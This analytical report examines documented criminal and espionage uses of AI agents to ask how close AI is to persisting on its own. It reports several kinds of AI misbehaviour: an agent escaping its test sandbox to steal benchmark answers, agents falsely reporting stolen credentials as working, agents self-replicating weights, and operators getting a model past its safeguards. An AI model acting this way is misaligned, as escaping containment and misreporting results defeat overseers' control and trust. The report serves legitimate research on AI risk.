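# What criminal use of AI agents shows about whether rogue AI could persist on its own

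## What autonomous persistence means and why criminal cases bear on it

Autonomous persistence is the continued operation of an AI system, with the resources it needs, without human help and despite attempts to stop it. Researchers have tested AI systems for parts of this ability since 2023. Since 2025, crime and espionage have provided a second source of evidence. People have deployed AI agents that break into computer networks, steal the passwords and keys they find there, move on to other machines and keep their access. A malicious agent operation is an attack in which AI agents do some or all of the work for the people who deploy them. Such an operation involves much of what an AI system would have to do to persist on its own, but people direct it. The question is how far AI agents are from being able to steal and keep access without that direction.

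### Agents, and where the model runs

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take many actions in a row towards a goal. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. A "scaffolding" program sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action it can take. The model writes out some reasoning and then a next action. The program carries out that action on a computer, such as running code or opening a web page. It then adds the result to a record of the steps so far and sends the record back to the model, which produces another action. The loop continues until the model returns an answer or the program stops it.

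An agent has two parts, the scaffolding and the model, which can run on different computers. The scaffolding is ordinary software. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. It needs specialised chips (GPUs) to run at a useful speed.

The company behind a hosted model keeps the weights (the model's trained parameters) on its own machines, and outsiders use the model through a service. Their software sends text along with an API key, a type of credential, which is any password, key or token that proves to a computer system who is asking. The service bills the key's owner, and the company can cancel the key. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as one in Alibaba's Qwen family, and run it on suitable hardware without a key that the company could cancel.

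This difference matters a great deal for persistence, because an agent that runs on a hosted model doesn't have the weights it would need to copy. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set agents to copy themselves from machine to machine. The Qwen agents transferred their own weights. The agents that ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's hosted models could not, so the researchers gave them Qwen's weights to install instead. Autonomous replication is an AI system setting up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. On a strict reading, a Claude agent that installs Qwen hasn't done this, because it has set up a different system. It has still left a working model running outside any AI company's service, and Air and colleagues list this kind of substitution among the ways a capable system might get round the lack of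 access to its own weights.

Model weights are not especially hard to move. The larger Qwen model in those experiments was about 119 gigabytes, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. Training a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of only a few can run it. Barnett sees no reliable way to verify that every copy is gone once a developer has released the weights or a thief has taken them.

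### What "rogue" means, and what it leaves open

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of its developer and everyone else. This definition is about control, not motive, and much of the public argument about the word comes from confusing the two. In a 2026 case reported by Scientific American, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark of hacking skill, with the usual safeguards loosened. The agent escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the hidden answers. An expert quoted in the article objected that the agent had "not gone rogue", because it had a task and cheated. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar objection that agents in an Anthropic case did exactly what people had told them to do.

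The objection is right that the goal came from a person, but giving an agent a test is not the same as controlling it when it breaks in to get the answers. If the label is defined by control, it seems to fit for as long as the break-in lasted. The objection is stronger on persistence, because an agent that cheats to finish a test has no evident reason to keep itself running once the test is over.

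The idea that an AI system might sustain itself is older than any of these incidents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave it a working definition in 2023 under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability, in the account by Kinniment and colleagues, to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
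- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another

They deliberately left out escape from the developer, so that the threshold would still be informative if the weights had already leaked or been stolen. This makes criminal cases more relevant. When a person installs an open-weight model on a private server and points it at a target, the agent doesn't need to escape, and the remaining question is how well it handles the rest of the list.

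In 2024 METR developed the idea into its present form in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Air and colleagues credit it with defining autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Barnett draws on METR's work to describe future systems that acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. The claims that the number of such systems would grow and that attempts to shut them down would fail need separate evidence.

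Later writers have set quite different standards, which makes misunderstandings easy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself (weights, application code and the software environment they run in) on other machines without human supervision. An agent could meet that definition and lose every copy soon afterwards. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a variant from Anthropic that includes "surviving autonomously", but only where no human steps in to stop the model. A process on a forgotten server might meet that standard. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) requires that the system be able to migrate, replicate or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut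 it down. That is much closer to autonomous persistence, which means surviving attempts to stop the system. Replication is one way to achieve this, but a single copy that kept moving might also survive.

AI agents can also go rogue without anything like a rebellion. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), "rogue replication" arises when agents that can copy themselves and secure computing power outlive the task for which an organisation deployed them. The organisation believes it has decommissioned them, but they keep using resources and taking actions that nobody oversees.

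*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is the familiar one, since anything on the internet is in principle open to unauthorised access by technical means or trickery. Breaking out, in the ordinary sense, means leaving a space meant to contain the system. The Hugging Face case involved both. Writing in October 2026, Sourbut counts breaking in and breaking out as having already happened, and full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

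Autonomous persistence would come through full escape or infiltration. Full escape would presumably mean that the system itself, not just the effects of its actions, ends up somewhere its developer cannot reach. Infiltration would make the AI an insider. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British security think-tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting access that others have given them, and extends the idea to AI systems that take over tasks from staff. An AI insider would have little need to steal computing power, because the organisation it works in already pays for it. Criminals' agents mostly provide evidence about breaking in, so the cases bear only partly on whether a rogue AI could persist on its own.

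### How an intrusion proceeds

Network intrusions tend to follow similar steps. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, and its entry on a September 2025 operation shows how an AI agent fits into those steps. The attackers were probably a Chinese espionage group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 (it gives GTG numbers to groups it has observed misusing AI). According to MITRE, the group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The group was spying, but theft for profit involves much the same steps.

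Intruders begin with reconnaissance, which means finding out what machines the target has and what runs on them. They then exploit a weakness in an internet-facing system to get in. That system is often not the one they want, so they map the internal network and search for credentials that let them log in to other systems as if they were legitimate users. Moving from one compromised system to others in the same network is called lateral movement. Along the way, intruders establish a foothold, meaning continuing access to a compromised system, so that they don't have to break in again. Then they collect data, sort it by value and transfer it out of the network. In the GTG-1002 operation, the agent worked at every stage and documented its progress along the way.

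Security specialists often use the word "persistence" for a foothold, meaning lasting access to a victim's system, whereas autonomous persistence is the lasting operation of the agent itself. An agent may lose every foothold it has and still be running on its provider's servers. A foothold in a victim's network may also keep working after the provider closes the account behind the agent and the agent stops running.

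The people in the GTG-1002 operation typed much less than intruders normally would, but they still obtained access to the agent, broke the attacks into separate tasks, and got the model past its safeguards. They also ran dedicated servers that gave the agent its tools and stored the operation's state between sessions, so the campaign's continuity depended on machines that people had set up. Before stolen data left a victim's network, a person reviewed the agent's summary of it and approved the transfer.

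### What persistence requires, and who supplies it

Comparing the definitions with the stages of an intrusion yields seven things a system would need to persist on its own. For each, the table shows who supplied it in the GTG-1002 operation and what an agent would face alone.

| Requirement | Who supplied it for GTG-1002 | What an agent would need without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| A model to run | Operators, who obtained access to a hosted model | Access that nobody revokes, or a copy of a model's weights |
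| Computing power | Anthropic for the model; operators for the tools and stored progress | Machines able to run a model, whether rented or taken over |
| Money, or stolen substitutes for it | Operators | An income, or resources at someone else's expense |
| Credentials | The agent, inside victims' networks | Credentials that open useful accounts, not just interesting files |
| Ability to spread | The agent spread its access; the model stayed with Anthropic | A working copy on another machine |
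| Survival after discovery | The agent made a way back into victims' systems; its own operation hung on the operators' access | A way to keep running after someone cuts off a machine or an account |
| A goal that keeps the system going | Operators, task by task | A leftover task, or a goal that gives it reason to continue |

The agent's contributions are mostly in the middle of the table. It did the work inside the victims' networks, while the operators or Anthropic supplied most of what kept it running. Stolen credentials are the most likely link between that work and what an agent needs to keep running, because they sometimes open an account that pays for computing power or access to a model.

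This division varies between operations. If the operators run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no AI company is involved that could cancel their account. The operators then supply more at the start and perhaps less later on. When a person sets up a server once and leaves, what the agent does afterwards is fairly good evidence of what it could do if it obtained a server some other way. But a case in which a person approves every data transfer provides no evidence about what the agent would do with nobody there to approve them.

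Operators help agents in some ordinary ways that are easy to overlook. Renting computing power from a cloud provider can require proof of identity, and in February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed such checks among the steps that AI models could not reliably complete. A criminal with real or forged papers can pass these checks before the agent starts. METR's early test tasks included having an agent set itself to start again when its machine restarts, but in a criminal operation someone can log in and restart the agent.

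The goal is the hardest requirement to assess from outside. Operators give an agent a goal through their instructions, and when the instructions stop, the agent may no longer have a reason to act. An agent on its own would need either an assignment open-ended enough to still apply after the people who gave it stop paying attention, or a tendency, learned in training, to carry on. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that such a tendency could come from training that rewards agents for solving a problem by whatever means they can find.

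### From a criminal's agent to one without a director

A criminal case can prove that an agent can carry out a step, but not that it would do so unasked or could do so without help.

Air and colleagues make the same distinction between capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) and propensity (whether it tries). Criminal cases are nearly all evidence about capability, because the operators provide the intention. The cases may even hide the agent's own propensity. GTG-1002's operators had to get Claude past its safeguards, which suggests that the model would not have chosen to break into systems on its own, but this is weak evidence about what a model without safety training would do. Kinniment and colleagues at METR also overrode refusals, because they wanted to measure capability and not propensity. When a model refused part of a test task, human overseers rewrote the refusal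 as agreement and let the model continue. They did this ten times in a single run of a phishing exercise.

Air and colleagues point out that a rogue frontier system trying to persist unaided would face barriers that a criminal's agent does not. It would have to get its weights out of its developer's control or recreate them, and then find hardware that could run them, which for the most capable models may mean a lot of specialised equipment. Criminals seldom have reason to test whether an agent could do this, since most would rather keep control of an agent that earns them money.

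## How much of an attack the agents run without people

Criminals and spies keep very different amounts of control over the agents they deploy. In the best-documented cases, the human share of an operation, meaning the part of its work or decisions that people handle, fell a long way between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. How far it fell depends on whether one counts execution, tactical choice, target choice or purpose. Execution means carrying out a step, such as scanning a machine or copying a file. Tactical choice means deciding which step comes next, target choice means deciding whom to attack, and purpose is what the attack is for. An agent can do nearly all the execution while people alone decide the purpose, and a single percentage for "autonomy" mixes the two.

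### From directing to approving

In June 2025, Anthropic's threat investigators identified GTG-2002, an extortion campaign whose method they described as "vibe hacking". Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the attackers started from compromised remote-access connections, so they apparently already had a way into their victims' networks. People remained "very much in the loop" and directed the work. GTG-2002 is decent evidence that an agent can do hacking work under human direction, but weak evidence about anything beyond that.

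GTG-1002, the espionage group that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, left much more to the agent. Operators entered targets, and the group's software set Claude to work on several of them in parallel. Claude handled most of each stage without guidance, including working out which credentials opened which systems and which stolen data was likely to have intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It confirmed that the group got into a handful of its roughly 30 targets.

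People intervened at a few fixed points to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the final transfer of data. Anthropic's account is slightly inconsistent about the credentials. In one passage, people authorise their use in general, but in another they do so only for "particularly sensitive systems". If the narrower version is right, Claude moved through the less sensitive parts of a victim's network without human approval.

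The operators' software also did some work that a reader might credit to the model, such as moving the attack from one stage to the next. People wrote that software before the campaign began, and Anthropic's percentages seem to cover only the running of the campaign. An agent on its own would need equivalent software. This is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2025 because anyone can now download public frameworks that do much of the same job, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

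### What a ten-minute approval amounts to

Anthropic published timings for two sequences from the GTG-1002 campaign, which allow a rough check on the percentages. In the first, Claude looked for a way into a target, prepared an exploit, used it, and explored the systems inside. This took the agent 1–4 hours and the human operator 2–10 minutes. The operator's share of their combined time was therefore between 0.8% (2 minutes for the operator and 4 hours for the agent) and 14.3% (10 minutes and 1 hour).

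Those two extremes pair a quick person with a slow agent and a slow person with a quick agent. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long runs, the range would be much narrower, from 3.2% (2 minutes and 1 hour) to 4.0% (10 minutes and 4 hours). In the second sequence, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted account details and sorted them. Claude took 2–6 hours and the operator 5–20 minutes, which gives similar percentages.

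| Human share, by what one counts | Breaking in | Taking a database |
|---|---|---|
| Time, widest possible range | 0.8–14.3% | 1.4–14.3% |
| Time, pairing short with short and long with long | 3.2–4.0% | 4.0–5.3% |
| Listed steps, counting review and approval as one | 1 of 6 | 1 of 10 |
| Approvals to go ahead | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The human share of the time can't reach 20% in either sequence. Ten minutes of the operator's time would reach 20% only if the agent finished breaking in within 40 minutes, and the shortest time Anthropic gives is an hour. The estimate of 10–20% must therefore measure something other than time or include work outside these sequences, such as choosing the targets or persuading Claude that the operators worked for legitimate security firms. Anthropic says that it drew on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it gives no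 formula.

Another reason time is a poor unit is that faster models make people look more involved. If the agent in the first sequence had needed 30 minutes instead of an hour, the same ten-minute review would have risen from 14% of the total time to 25%. Counting steps is also unreliable, because the result depends on how finely the writer of the list divided the agent's work.

Counting approvals is a better measure, since everything else may depend on an approval that took ten minutes. When the operator reviewed Claude's findings and allowed the exploitation to go ahead, a refusal would presumably have kept the agent out of the network. But a count gives a careless click the same weight as a careful judgement, and it doesn't show when in the attack the approval came. In the database example, the operator decided what to keep only after the agent had copied the account details and created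 a way to get back in, when most of the damage to the victim had already happened.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the operators refused approval or what the agent did when nobody answered. Both would be more informative than any of these shares. If the operators approved nearly everything, a program that always answered yes could have replaced them, and the agent was closer to independent than "human approval" suggests. If they often refused because the findings were worthless, their review contributed a lot to the attack even though it took very little time.

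Spies may also keep approvals for reasons unrelated to what the agent can do. A clumsy intrusion into a government agency can expose a whole campaign. Approvals take up only 3–5% of the time, so one operator could in theory supervise 20 to 30 such sequences at once if the requests never overlapped. That is close to the number of organisations GTG-1002 attacked. Because supervision takes so little time, its use is not good evidence that the agent needed it.

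### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Some outside security researchers doubted Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 when it appeared. One fair complaint was that the company had given defenders nothing to check it against. Anthropic named no victims and listed none of the addresses or files that would let another company recognise the same attackers in its own records. Critics also objected that the tools were ordinary. Anthropic agrees that they were, since most were open-source programs for security testing, but says the group's framework combined them in a new way.

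Anthropic's main evidence for autonomy is speed. At its peak, the campaign generated thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second, which is too fast for a person to have typed each instruction. But an ordinary script can also send requests that fast, so the rate alone doesn't show how much the model was deciding. More useful evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out as text. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the agent was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader. That seems reasonable, though only Anthropic has the records needed to check this.

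The company also has a commercial interest in the story, since it argues in the same document that the abilities behind the attack make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Outside confirmation would therefore be useful, but this interest is a weak reason to reject the account, because a company does not obviously benefit from announcing that spies got its product to break into government agencies.

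Anthropic's report of September 2026 supplies some of what the critics had asked for, but about groups other than GTG-1002. It includes technical indicators for defenders and refers to Microsoft's work on the methods of one of these groups. It adds almost nothing about GTG-1002 itself, though it now describes a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", where in 2025 Anthropic had called the group state-sponsored without qualification. Anthropic also reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In those cases people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took, even when the operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions, as in one Russian espionage group.

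Google's findings are more useful on this point because its investigators have their own evidence. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that they have seen attackers use multi-agent frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Anthropic is therefore no longer the only source for the general claim that agents can run substantial parts of a real intrusion, though it is still the only source for the 80–90% figure.

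### The system Google found in 2026

In early September 2026, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack. Agents were handling parts of attacks under human direction, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026). On November 16, Google announced in its Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that this had changed.

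*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes an attack system that Google's researchers found on a server exposed to the internet. The system was connected to several language models, some of them running on local hardware. It followed security updates to popular web applications, inferred from each update what flaw the developers had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it automatically against sites that had not yet installed the update. The server also held victims' data and scripts for further work inside a network, including one that removed other attackers' footholds.

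Accounts differ on how much of the attack was automated. In Otto's article, Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish with no human involvement. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst in the Google group, makes a narrower claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). Her claim covers finding the flaw, writing the exploit, and using it to gain access, but nothing after that. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, is more cautious still and describes an "attempted break-in" without a person directing each step.

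Google's own scale of AI threats makes it harder to accept that the company was announcing an attack run end to end by AI. Its analysts put the current level at Stage 5, where AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, in *Google*). Google also expects relatively simple attacks that need little or no human involvement within three months, and complex ones within six, according to *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from InternetUA. Google would be unlikely to forecast such attacks if it had just announced one.

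These statements are consistent if "no human in the loop" means that nobody had to act between the publication of a security update and the attempt to break in. A person was involved before that. In one of the system's files, a comment in Russian marks where whoever installed it should enter the API keys, so somebody had to supply access to the hosted models. It is less clear whether the scripts on the server ran automatically after a successful break-in or a person started them.

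Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The stolen data shows that some break-ins succeeded, but the public accounts don't connect particular thefts to unattended runs. The date of the announcement also doesn't show when such attacks began, because Google could report the system only after finding the server. The system may already have been running in September.

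Even on the narrower reading, this operator had dropped the human approval that GTG-1002 kept between finding a weakness and exploiting it. But the job was easier, because a system that works from security updates starts with flaws that developers have just confirmed by fixing them. No single target matters much, and little is lost when an attempt fails. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, told Matthews's readers much the same about attackers in general, saying that they still mostly go after known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale. So the human share was lower in 2026 partly because the task was simpler. It doesn't follow that the same system could have run GTG-1002's campaign against chosen organisations without anyone approving the steps.

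Another weakness of the comparison between 2025 and 2026 is that companies publish the cases that stand out. Anthropic states that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". The human share fell in the most automated operations investigators have found, but the average attack may have changed much less.

### Errors with nobody there to catch them

Claude frequently overstated its findings in the GTG-1002 campaign and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic writes that the attackers had to validate all claimed results carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

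This is hard to reconcile with the published timings. An operator who spends two minutes, or even ten, on several hours of an agent's work can read a summary and approve a recommendation, but testing each credential and checking whether each discovery was really secret would normally take longer. Either the careful validation happened outside the two sequences, in which case their timings understate the human work, or the operators often acted on claims that nobody had checked. Acting on unchecked claims could explain why few intrusions succeeded, but good defences or Anthropic's account bans would explain it just as well.

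The false credentials are the more telling error, since testing credentials was part of Claude's job. Checking whether a password opens an account is about as easy as any task in an intrusion. An agent that reports success anyway has unreliable records as well as weak hacking skills, and the campaign used those records to resume work after an interruption. METR's 2023 definition of autonomous replication and adaptation included recognising when a strategy is failing. An agent without an operator might count an account as a backup and discover that it doesn't work only after losing everything else.

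The errors in autumn 2026 were easier to recover from. After vendors fixed two flaws in widely used web software on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. They came from many sources, and nobody has tied them to the system on the exposed server, but Google also found that some exploits from autonomous hacking tools failed.

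A broken exploit is usually obvious, because the attacker doesn't get in. The system can then try another version or another site without needing a person to notice the failure. Agents can fail often and still do a great deal of harm when attempts take so little effort. In August 2026, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in print-management software within a day of their disclosure. Attackers who are believed to have used models in the same way went on to hit hundreds of organisations, according to Riley. Vanderlee says that agents now troubleshoot their own errors and try several routes, but Google has published no error rate to compare with Claude's performance in 2025.

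Google's researchers found that frameworks running unattended also leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. A human operator may hold back when an attempt looks too conspicuous, and the automated systems evidently did so less. A criminal who wants to hit as many sites as possible before they update can accept the greater risk of detection, but it would be a more serious handicap for an agent trying to survive attempts to stop it.

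### Who decided what

The table separates the four kinds of control in each case. Some entries are inferences, especially for the system Google found, because the public accounts describe the software in more detail than the person behind it.

| | GTG-2002, 2025 | GTG-1002, 2025 | System Google found, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Agent, under people's direction | Agent, for most of the work | Software and models, at least as far as gaining access |
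| Tactical choice | Mainly people | Agent within each stage; people at the main transitions | Models, within a fixed procedure |
| Target choice | People | People, who entered each target | Operator in broad terms; perhaps the system for individual sites |
| Purpose | People: extortion | People: espionage | People; the exact aim is unknown |

Tactical choice changed most between the two 2025 campaigns. GTG-1002's agent could work for hours, choosing which systems to examine and which credentials to try, before a person had to decide anything. The system that Google found did not need permission, so it had less supervision than GTG-1002's agent. It probably also had less discretion, since the same procedure applied to every update. When a headline calls both systems autonomous, it is easy to confuse a lack of supervision with discretion.

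Agents may also have begun to choose some of the targets. The data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which Google takes as a sign of the operator's interests. If so, the operator chose the country and industries, and the system may have picked individual victims according to which had failed to update. That would give the system some choice over targets, but only a modest amount, because a person set the criterion.

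There is no sign in any of the three cases that an agent set its own purpose, but people had to renew that purpose more often in some cases than in others. GTG-1002's operators had to give their agent each new target. The system found in 2026 had something closer to a standing order to attack whatever developers had just fixed, and developers publish fixes all the time. If its operator had lost interest, that order would still have applied for as long as the server and at least one of the models kept running.

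## Stealing credentials and moving through networks

An attacker who gets in through a software flaw may lose access as soon as the victim installs an update. A stolen credential works until it expires or someone revokes it, which people rarely do before they know it was stolen. Credentials are therefore more useful than software flaws to an AI system that needs lasting access, and agents stole thousands of them in 2026.

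### Why a key is worth more than a flaw

Anyone with a valid key can log in to a system without breaking in, and the login looks much like any other in the system's records.

One stolen credential often leads to others because programs have to log in to each other. A web shop's software needs a password for the customer database, and its backup software needs one for the system that stores the copies. The programs keep these credentials where they can read them, so an intruder who controls the machine can often read them too. An administrator's credentials give more access, since administrators can usually create new accounts or see what other users see. If the victim supplies software to other companies, it may also hold credentials for its customers' systems.

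Anthropic describes a short chain of this kind in its September 2026 report. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, stole credentials for the remote-access system of a North African government agency. It used them to take over the server that managed the agency's accounts, then copied the entire credential database.

Theft of this kind is common with or without AI. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, identity compromise, which includes stolen credentials, was behind 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025. The report also found that attackers were increasingly getting in through software that customers had not updated. Flaws are also becoming more common. Otto reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August 2026, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025.

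Attackers mostly use flaws to get in and credentials to go further, though. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) is a study of attack campaigns from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The study covered more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, and in every one the attackers first got in through a vulnerable web application, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). The agents then harvested credentials to go further. An agent could perhaps persist on new flaws alone, but it would have to keep exploiting them before its victims updated their software. With a good set of credentials, it could miss a few flaws and still persist.

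### From one key to forty companies

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals that it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Most of their intrusions began with credentials that had already been stolen or exposed. One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that developers had left inside. Most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic associates with this operator began with keys from that search or with a separate stream of stolen developer tokens.

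In one intrusion, the attackers started with one stolen developer token and gained full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also stole more than 2,100 token sets (bundles of credentials that keep a user logged in) from more than 40 corporate tenants in about 34 hours. A tenant is one organisation's separate area within a shared cloud service. Anthropic writes that AI agents did nearly all the work.

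That is about one token set a minute, but the agents copied a store of logins that the provider kept rather than breaking in 2,100 separate times, so the total mostly reflects the size of that store. The three-hour case is better evidence of skill, because getting from a developer's access to an administrator's normally requires finding a route that nobody intended to exist. Anthropic doesn't report the human share for that intrusion separately.

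The operators generally gave the AI a broad goal, such as using a particular credential or getting data out of a list of systems. The AI then examined the environment, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and repeated this until it had finished. Anthropic thinks that very often the operators may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. If so, the expertise in those intrusions must have come largely from the agents. The operators still chose what to steal and what to do with it, and they ran the extortion.

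The affiliates' workflow also tested every credential before anyone used or sold it. Such tests would catch false claims like those Claude made in the GTG-1002 campaign, and an agent acting on its own could run them too.

In the cyber cases it investigated, Anthropic found only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in use. It found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which it attributes partly to extra safeguards on Mythos. The cases are therefore a poor guide to the limits of what current AI can do inside a network.

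### Hours instead of weeks

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who was probably after money used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built a system of several agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials, and fixed problems without an operator.

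The credentials belonged to third parties, CyberInsider reports, so the organisation the attacker had broken into served mainly as a base. The six hours include building and launching the system, but may leave out two of the main human contributions. They don't seem to include the first break-in, and SiliconANGLE describes the agents' instructions as "preconfigured", which suggests somebody had written them beforehand.

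Google has not published how many of the credentials worked. On a separate server, its researchers found a system that could sort and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services, so attackers can check credentials in bulk.

An intrusion into a single company's network can also take hours. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransom attack that Unit 42 responded to. Once the attacker had initial access, agents mapped the internal network, searched the company's source code, and took top-level administrator credentials and the master keys to its cloud AI systems. They didn't need a previously unknown flaw to do this. The attacker also had them leave an 80-page audit of the company's security. Some of what Unit 42 knows about the AI's role comes from what the attacker said during the ransom negotiations, but the investigators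 also found traces of several models working in parallel.

The attack took less than ten hours, and Cruz and colleagues estimate that human operators would normally need around two weeks. The agents were about 34 times as fast if all 336 hours in those two weeks are counted, but only eight times as fast if the human team works ten eight-hour days, or 80 hours. Much of the gain may therefore come from the agents working around the clock.

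In Dekel and Fakterman's campaigns, Faisal reports, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when an agent was, which makes the agent about 17 times as fast. Yet one campaign ran for 12 days and involved just over 8,000 commands, which would have taken about three hours at 1.4 seconds each.

So the agent wasn't issuing commands for most of those 12 days. Some commands take a long time to run, and an operator may have left the agent idle. But Unit 42 found that people made the strategic decisions in these campaigns, such as telling the agent to go after a payment system, and an agent that has to wait for such decisions can only go as fast as the person making them. Without an operator, it would lose that guidance but would no longer have to wait for it.

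The agents moved between machines quickly once they had credentials. In one campaign, an agent on a Linux server used stolen credentials to get into a Windows server. Within two minutes it began installing backdoors there, and over the next 26 minutes it put them in more than 40 locations. The backdoors were small programs that let the attacker back in, not copies of the agent or its model.

### How often the attacks succeeded

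Switzerland's cybersecurity agency has confirmed five attacks that used AI agents, four of which succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the targets were critical infrastructure operators, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications suppliers. The attackers got into two of those three but caused no major disruption. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or established how much of the work they did themselves rather than through the agents.

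Four successes in five reported attacks is not a useful measure of how often the agents succeed, because an organisation that blocked an agent may not have noticed the attack or thought it worth reporting. All five reports arrived within a few days, and the smaller companies among the victims reported voluntarily. Two days before its director gave these figures, the agency had said in its first notice that the agents got into every victim known at the time. The failed attack may have come to light later, but the agency has not explained the change.

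The results were very different in a Unit 42 case with a fuller count of attempts. IT Brew reports that the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets through a mix of autonomous and manual work, and that Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. That is less than 1%, although there may have been others it could not confirm.

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a more selective campaign. The attackers carried out 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations, and gained unauthorised access or retrieved data at ten of them, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). Human operators ran the operations, although Unit 42's title calls the AI autonomous.

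These rates differ so much mainly because they have different denominators. Attackers who try every system they can find fail far more often than those who choose their targets. An agent's ability to persist depends more on its number of successes than on its success rate, as long as the failures don't lead defenders back to it.

More automation does not always mean more stolen data, either. TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security division, examined three servers that attackers of Japanese organisations had left exposed, as The Hacker News reported in October 2026. On the first server, a platform with 44 agents handled the whole workflow and tested at least 19 organisations in a short period. On the second, a person led a 24-day campaign and used a language model for planning and for building tools. On the third, an experienced operator used AI only to help write tools, over at least six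 campaigns.

The clearest theft in TrendAI's account involves the second server, which had a human leader. That attacker got into a mapping system that still had its default credentials and took property records, email data and more credentials. TrendAI describes the 44 agents testing organisations' defences and producing neatly formatted reports, but describes no comparable theft by them.

Tests on simulated networks count failures as well as successes, so they can give a success rate. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network. In the institute's April 2026 evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms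 carried no penalty. Developers have released stronger models since then, so this result is better read as a minimum for current models.

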